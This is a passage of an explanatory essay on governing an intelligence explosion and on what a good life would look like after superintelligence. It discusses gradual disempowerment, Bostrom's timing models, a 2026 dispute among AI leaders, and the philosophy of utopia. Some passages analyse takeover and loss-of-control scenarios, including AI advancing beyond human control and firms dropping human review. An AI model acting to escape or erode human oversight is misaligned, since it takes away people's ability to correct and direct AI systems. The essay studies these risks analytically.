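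Chan and colleagues first propose that companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, require companies to run risky systems on isolated networks, and prepare emergency plans. To protect citizens from the state, they want civil society to have AI good enough to detect and contest officials' unlawful uses of AI. They acknowledge that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

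### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a machine rebellion or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions could neglect them with little consequence to themselves. In some oil-rich states, rulers already have less need to please taxpayers because they rely on oil revenue.

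Competition would drive the change, and faster machines would strengthen that pressure. Suppose a project takes nine days of work and one day of review by a manager. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time, which few firms would think worth the risk. If AI makes the work a hundred times faster, the work takes about two hours, but the review still takes a day. A firm that skips the review is then about twelve times as fast as one that doesn't. Firms might regret losing oversight but feel they had no choice.

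The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). People might keep the right to vote and own property but be unable to tell whether the systems they depended on were serving them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because building better AI takes chip factories, power stations and working courts, which a society with failing institutions might not be able to maintain. Progress would then slow, giving people a chance to regain influence. But if machines also ran the factories and the courts, progress could continue after people were no longer needed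 for it.

Laws could counter the pressure to replace people by requiring a human decision in hospitals, courts or the army, so that no competitor gains by removing it. This works only if the person deciding has enough time and knowledge to disagree with the machine. A slower takeoff would give people more time, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to replace them.

### The case for speed

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence could end disease and ageing, a delay would mean that a great many people die who could have been saved. Bostrom's 2014 book persuaded many people that superintelligence was dangerous, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives these deaths great weight. He rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart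 disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

His simplest model asks whether launching superintelligence immediately would give people now alive more years on average than never launching it. He assumes they have 40 years left without it. If it succeeded, he assumes they would face only the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Launching is then better if

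(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

In practice people could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom's next model finds the delay that gives the most expected years of life:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

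Here p is the initial risk of catastrophe, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. He sets these rates at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r equals −ln(1 − g). When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.

| Risk at the start | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
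|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting makes little sense if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it quickly. But under the model, it can be best to launch while the danger is still high. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch is as soon as the chance of killing everyone falls below about 19%.

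It also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 means one person in 40 dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about one person in 130 a year, because most people are fairly young and will die much later. At the actual death rate, a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year would justify waiting about ten years instead of eight months.

Bostrom distinguishes the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. He therefore favours a policy of "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly at first and then pausing for some months or a few years.

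The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the argument accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second. A more basic objection is that the model counts only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and in 2003 Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the narrower view, which counts only living people, is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered.

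The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient accepts a risk to their own life, but an AI company would be accepting it for eight billion people, most of whom have not been asked. They would not all make the same choice. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. He also says few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that could double the years they had left.

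The case for developing superintelligence quickly depends on how likely medicine is to slow aging without it. Bostrom estimates that if ordinary research were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

### The November 2026 dispute

Even if a superintelligence were safe to launch, people would still have to settle how much it should decide. This became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving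 cars, arguing that people should drive much less once machines are clearly safer drivers.

Mills connected the view with past remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In his 2024 essay he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

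Rivals had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that trading all "agency and control" for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

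Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought AI should not govern society, but that more automation of tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes and thought some uses might have to slow down or stop while people adapted to losing their jobs. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Axios stood by its report.

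The leaders' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI, and Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover. The Axios report relies on anonymous sources and describes some employees, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic as a company wants. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

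His distinction is sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt it would hold. A government could let AI assess benefit claims, then set the rules for assessing them, then draft the budget, and each step would look like automating a task. A better test might be whether people could take back a decision they had handed to AI. Voters could ban self-driving cars next year if they proved dangerous, but might not be able to take back control of a tax system that no living official understood. The test applies equally to OpenAI and Meta, which also build systems to do more and more work without supervision.

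Some people openly defend handing full control to an AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for humanity, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with human interests. Such an AI might well govern better than people do. Teslo asks how anyone could verify its benevolence, and how most of humanity would consent. Even if someone could verify its benevolence, the question of consent would remain, because a utopia requires that people keep a say in their lives.

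Others expect a handover of control to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the industry's "silent consensus". He told an audience in October that people hold it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If enough of the people building AI believe this, they may not try very hard to prevent the handover.

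### Whether a slower takeoff would help

The companies have begun to ask for limits. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI starts to advance beyond human control. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei has said that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors. Yet Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude speeds up development of the next, and no company gains by being the only one to stop.

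Slowing an extremely fast takeoff would sacrifice little of its benefit. If progress sped up tenfold, a cure that is 50 years away at the old pace would arrive in five years. With a fivefold speedup it would arrive in ten, which would still save 40 years instead of 45. The slower pace would also give everyone involved in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis twice as long to think.

If the cure would have ended all deaths, about 310 million people, or nearly 4% of those now alive, would still die because of the five extra years. If we count only people now alive, the slower takeoff would be worth these deaths as long as it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about four percentage points. A much smaller reduction would be enough if the cure prevented only some deaths, or if we counted future generations too.

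A slower takeoff might not lower the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects. A government that enforced a pause strictly enough to prevent this could acquire dangerous powers of its own, and a temporary pause could become permanent. If developers stopped training new models for four years while the world's stock of chips doubled every year, they would resume with 16 times the computing power, and the takeoff might then be faster than the one they had postponed. Meanwhile, the world would still face the dangers of the AI it already had.

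Slowing a tenfold takeoff probably makes a good outcome more likely if the leading developers slow down together, under rules they can verify and that expire unless governments renew them. The best time to slow down would be after they have built a powerful system but before they use it widely, when safety researchers would have the most to study. That stage might last only a few months, and treaties usually take years to negotiate. Governments would therefore need to agree on the rules before anyone knew which company or country would build such a system first.

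## Bostrom's solved world: whether plenty would make a good life

Suppose governments manage the takeoff well. The machines stay safe, nobody seizes power, medicine ends most disease, and everyone gets a share of the wealth. People would still have to find something worth doing with their lives. Bostrom (2024) takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia*, which, unlike *Superintelligence*, assumes that everything goes right and asks whether people would want the result.

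### When nothing needs doing

Bostrom imagines a civilisation at technological maturity, meaning it has developed nearly every capability that physics allows. He calls it a "solved world" if it also uses those capabilities well. People there could reshape their surroundings, bodies and minds almost at will.

Bostrom calls the loss of all paid work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of nearly every practical reason for effort "deep redundancy". A teacher who lost their job to a machine would still have reasons to learn Italian, keep fit, decorate the house and comfort a friend. In a solved world, these reasons would disappear too. Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* gives some of the book's examples. Tiny robots could exercise the teacher's muscles overnight, an AI could edit Italian straight into the brain, and an AI companion might comfort the friend better than the teacher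 could.

Society could face the two problems at very different times. If Binder is right about how fast automated industry could grow, most people might stop needing to work within a decade or so of full automation. Deep redundancy also needs technologies that nobody knows how to build, such as brain editing, and The Independent describes it as years or millennia away.

Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Hammerton finds this persuasive. Deep redundancy is harder to address because practical needs also give life structure. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares these needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together.

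### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks intellectuals dismiss too quickly and which might matter most. People distrust it partly because they associate it with drugs, but mature technology could provide intense pleasure without the squalor or harm of drug use.

He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning that the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as a beautiful landscape or a deep truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes people with enhanced minds enjoying art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

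People could also be active. Some activities are worth doing for their own sake, and others need only a made-up goal. A golfer has no practical need to get a ball into a hole, but deciding to get it there with a club gives the golfer something to do. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. An easier way needn't spoil it, since climbers already choose to climb mountains when they could take a helicopter.

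Other people could supply purposes that are less arbitrary. Guests at a wedding want to hear what the couple's friend has to say, so a better speech from an AI would not be a substitute. A tradition may require its members to perform a ritual themselves, and a grandmother may have wanted her own descendants to remember her. Bostrom thinks many such "quiet values" are hard to notice while there is pain to relieve and injustice to fight.

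Some of his examples are contrived. In one, a person arranges to be unhappy unless a friend completes a task, which gives the friend a real reason to do it. This resembles a parent asking a small child to "help" with the cooking, and adults might resent the arrangement once they understood it. The wedding speech is a better example because the guests want to hear the friend's own words and are not doing the friend a favour.

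Even so, such a life might have less meaning than some lives have now. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and machines in a solved world would produce all of it. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that one plausible theory allows a meaningful life in utopia, but that he doesn't defend the theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

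Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) suggests that people may not need purpose as much as Bostrom assumes. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and Western academics may worry most about losing it. This is a good reason not to build a whole society around one group's fear of idleness, though it won't console people who do feel the loss.

### Keynes and the use of leisure

The economist John Maynard Keynes considered the milder problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. He was about right on income, but Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that working time has fallen by perhaps a quarter, because people took most of the gain as extra consumption. Much of that consumption was of positional goods, which people value for being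 better than other people's. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, no amount of growth can satisfy both.

Keynes had noticed that the desire to be superior to others might have no limit, but he expected most people's other needs to be met. He thought the lasting difficulty would be learning to live well without economic pressure. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" of the kind he saw among wealthy wives, who no longer had to cook or mend and could find nothing they enjoyed more.

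This supports Bostrom's case for teaching people how to use leisure. But Keynes also thought most people would need a little work to be content, and he wanted to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts, which would be impossible in a solved world because no work would remain.

### Williams on boredom in an endless life

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that living for ever would be unbearable. His title comes from a play about a woman who took an elixir and has been 42 for three centuries. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose.

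Williams thought that what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to raise a child or finish a book, give people a reason to go on living. The desire for food does not, because it matters only if the person is going to live anyway. He thought an immortal whose character stayed the same would eventually have done everything that character could care about. If the character kept changing, the immortal might never run out of interests, but the person who first became immortal would have little reason to look forward to a stranger's life.

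Bostrom answers the first half of this dilemma by saying that although some pleasures wear out, others can be enjoyed again and again. Astral Codex Ten quotes his remark that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier. The philosopher John Martin Fischer made a similar reply to Williams in 1994, pointing to repeatable pleasures such as music, sex and good food. These might make a long life pleasant, but Williams could still ask whether they give anyone a reason to want another thousand years.

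Brain editing could remove boredom altogether, but Williams would not have counted that as a solution. He thought of boredom as close to perception, a response to how little a person's surroundings now offer them. On that view, removing the boredom would not fix what caused it.

The second half of the dilemma fits Bostrom's world closely, because he expects people to remake themselves. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* calls it a fantasy that humans could live there and keep the desires they evolved on the savanna. Gradual change may not be so bad, since a ten-year-old who doesn't share an adult's interests can still look forward to growing up. But Bostrom's later paper on timing assumes lives of about 1,400 years. If a person's main interests changed completely every 50 years, such a life would contain 28 sets of interests. Williams gives people a reason to want some continuity, but his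 argument doesn't show that a life of 150 years, or even 500, would be too long.

### Nozick's machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine. A person floats in a tank while electrodes produce any experience they have chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and everything seems real to them. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things and not just feel that they are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

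If he is right, pleasure alone is not enough, however well engineers design it. Bostrom's other sources of value partly meet the objection, since people in a solved world could have real friends, see real mountains and understand theorems.

Later experiments weaken Nozick's appeal to what people would choose. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it. Nearly half preferred to stay, even when he told them nothing about their real lives. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for the life a person already has. But about half chose to leave, which would be surprising if reality didn't matter to people at all.

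Nozick also described a "result machine", which gives the world whatever a person would have achieved. Someone who wanted to cure a disease would press a button, and the disease would be gone. He found this disturbing because the machine would be living people's lives for them. A superintelligence that did everything better than people would be close to such a machine. The result machine is a stronger objection to Bostrom than the experience machine, because the world it creates is real. But the objection has limits. A dying patient cares far more about the cure than about who deserves credit for it, and it would be cruel to preserve a disease so that researchers could feel useful.

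### Suits and the last occupation

Bernard Suits, another philosopher, thought that people in utopia would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer accepts the rule against carrying the ball to the hole because the rule makes golf possible. Suits imagined a world where machines supply every good on request and science is complete. Anyone who worked there would be choosing to do so despite having an easier way, so the work would be a game.

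One of Suits's characters builds houses although he could have one just by asking. Another investigates scientific questions whose answers are already in the computers, and refuses to look them up, like someone doing a crossword. This supports Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose. Suits goes further, because he thinks game-playing is the ideal of existence and not a substitute for something better.

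Yet at the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of this utopia collapsing. The builders and investigators decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They convince themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers.

The October 2026 survey of early-career mathematicians gives this fear some support, since most felt less motivated to do research even though they could still enjoy the beauty of a theorem that AI had proved. But many also feared for their careers, so the survey can't show how they would feel if their income were secure but their work were no longer needed.

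Games might also lose their suspense. Astral Codex Ten imagines a world where genetics and training are so well understood that a computer can predict exactly how much each weightlifter will lift in two years. Or athletes might have artificial bodies, in which case the richest would win. Millions of people still play chess even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, because they want to beat each other. But the result of a chess game is still uncertain, and players in a solved world might have to agree to keep their abilities limited and somewhat unpredictable to preserve that uncertainty.

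Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and climbers who fall really die. The reviewer liked this idea more than almost anything else in the book, and also imagined farming communities that go hungry if the crop fails. The reviewer also suggested living as Napoleon for a century with no memory of one's real life, but that would put people back in Nozick's experience machine.

### Nozick's framework for many utopias

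A climber, a monk and a person who wants only tea could all live well by their own standards, but perhaps not under the same rules. Nozick asked whether one kind of life could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and concluded that no single community could be the best for everyone.

He first imagined that anyone could create a world with whatever inhabitants they liked, but that the inhabitants could leave for worlds of their own. A world would last only if nobody in it could imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. If someone created a world of adoring servants, the servants would soon leave. Real people can't create worlds, but they could set up communities and recruit members. One community might share all property and another might live by strict religious rules. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence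 society should we aim for?* describes the result as a "meta-utopia", in which people can leave a community as they wish and no community may impose its vision on the others.

Abundance would help, since people stay in communities they dislike partly because they can't afford to move. It would also let small groups support themselves. Nozick's framework fits Bostrom's account well, because communities could preserve traditions and set their own limits on technology.

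But a right to leave protects people only if they know about other ways of living and can want them. Nozick saw that this made children a problem. If people could edit minds, a community could remove its members' wish to leave, and the right would then do little to protect them. Someone outside the community would have to decide which kinds of upbringing and brain editing to forbid, and that decision would apply to everyone. Communities would also have to agree on matters that affect them all, such as whether to settle other planets and what rights to give digital minds.

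### A near-best future as a narrow target

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that even a world like this could fall far short of what is possible. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. But they call a future "mostly great" only if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

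MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They share the usual intuition that the guarantee is better but conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

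One reason is that a single error could spoil a future that went well in every other way. People might own and use digital minds that deserve rights. They might fill the world with blissful beings that have no freedom or friendship, when those are what make life good, or pursue freedom and friendship when only bliss matters. People could have abundance and still not know which of these is the mistake.

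MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by multiplying five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

value of the future = a × b × c × d × e

The average value is 1/32, or about 0.03, while the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

The result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If the value of a future were the *average* of the same five factors, about 69% of futures would achieve at least half the value of the best in a thousand. Multiplication makes sense for some factors, since a galaxy of machines that feel nothing might be worthless however much freedom they had. It makes less sense for others, because a world with excellent friendships and mediocre art would still be good.

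Their other argument is that if twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, a future confined to our solar system loses nearly all the value it could have had, because other galaxies could support vastly more people. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how much good more lives can add may be satisfied with a smaller future, though MacAskill and Moorhouse find problems with most such views. Even if they are right about all this, the inhabitants of a common-sense utopia need not have any reason to feel deprived. Moorhouse similarly says in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the joy and freedom of such a utopia would be entirely real even if they were a tiny fraction of what was possible.

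People might still reach a narrow target by aiming at it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most will agree on what it is. People agree about health and wealth today largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who values only pleasure and one who values achievement will want very different things. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical mistakes, but people might choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, or ignore advice they dislike.

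Trade between groups with different values offers more hope. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a few wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies, so both would get nearly everything they wanted. But a group could extort concessions by threatening to create something that others abhor, such as suffering animals. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10% of the best possible.

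*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction, although people could spread suffering across the universe. This is a serious gap in the simple model, since gaining more power and territory could make the future worse. The critic also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of acting now. For example, a space treaty signed today might prevent a better one that a superintelligence could have helped to write.

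A reader in the discussion with Moorhouse asks why people should aim for a distant island they will probably miss when they could improve the ship they are on. The reader cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that moving toward the ideal may mean moving away from the nearest improvement. Moorhouse hopes that both approaches lead to much the same actions, since a concentration of power, for example, looks bad under either. For now, they probably do. If they did conflict, giving up a very good world for a small chance at the best one would require great confidence in a theory of value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give many reasons not to have that confidence.

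### Keeping good futures within reach

MacAskill doesn't want people to commit to one ideal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he notes that earlier generations were often sure they knew what a perfect society was, and that their utopias now look dystopian. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can find its way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Society could benefit from reaching this state before knowing which future is best, just as a teenager can benefit from a good education before choosing a career.

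MacAskill contrasts this with Kevin Kelly's "protopianism", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, because it offers no way to decide whether to hurry towards cures or slow down for safety.

A viatopia would have wealth, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and very little risk of catastrophe. It would keep many options open, let different moral views flourish and help better arguments win. Ord and MacAskill had earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which a safe society debates what to do before making permanent choices. With help from fast AI, the reflection might not take long.

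Forethought's newsletter version of the essay defines viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. It is hard to judge whether a society meets this threshold without knowing what the best future is. The list of features is more useful than the definition, but it doesn't settle MacAskill's own example, where wealth is a reason to hurry but safety is a reason to wait. One reader also objects to the word "we", because humanity has never managed to hold the kind of discussion MacAskill imagines.

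Still, viatopia is a better aim than any detailed utopia. A society that stays free and peaceful can correct mistakes about purpose or digital minds that locking in an answer would make permanent. This gives people who disagree about the good life a reason to cooperate for now. But keeping every option open for ever would rule out some of the best things people do, such as having children, because they can't be undone.

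### What more intelligence would leave undecided

An intelligence explosion could directly supply health, time and wealth. It could cure diseases once the necessary trials are over, lengthen lives, free people from jobs and, after enough building, give everyone what only the rich have now. The philosopher John Rawls would have counted several of these as primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. For anyone who is ill, hungry or exhausted, these benefits matter far more than the danger of boredom.

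Other goods depend on what people do with this abundance. The wealth reaches everyone only if its owners or their governments share it. People keep a say in decisions only if they refuse to give it up, even when machines would decide better. And people feel needed as friends only if others still want their company once machines are more charming.

Even excellent advice might not settle what to want. Suppose a bored immortal could become someone who loves astronomy or someone who is content with tea. An AI could predict that either future self would be delighted with the change, so predicted satisfaction would be no reason to choose one over the other. If one life is in fact better, a superintelligence might be able to tell which, even if people couldn't. Bostrom has suggested that the human brain may be bad at philosophy. People would still have to decide whether to believe the answer and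 act on it, unless somebody imposed it on them.

Communities would face such choices too. A climber might enter one of Bostrom's danger zones after agreeing not to be rescued, then fall into a crevasse and beg for help. Rescue would be easy, and an AI might have predicted the change of heart. But always rescuing people would remove the risk the climber wanted, while never rescuing them would leave people to die asking to be saved. Before anyone sets out, the community has to decide whether to honour a climber's original agreement or a later plea for help.
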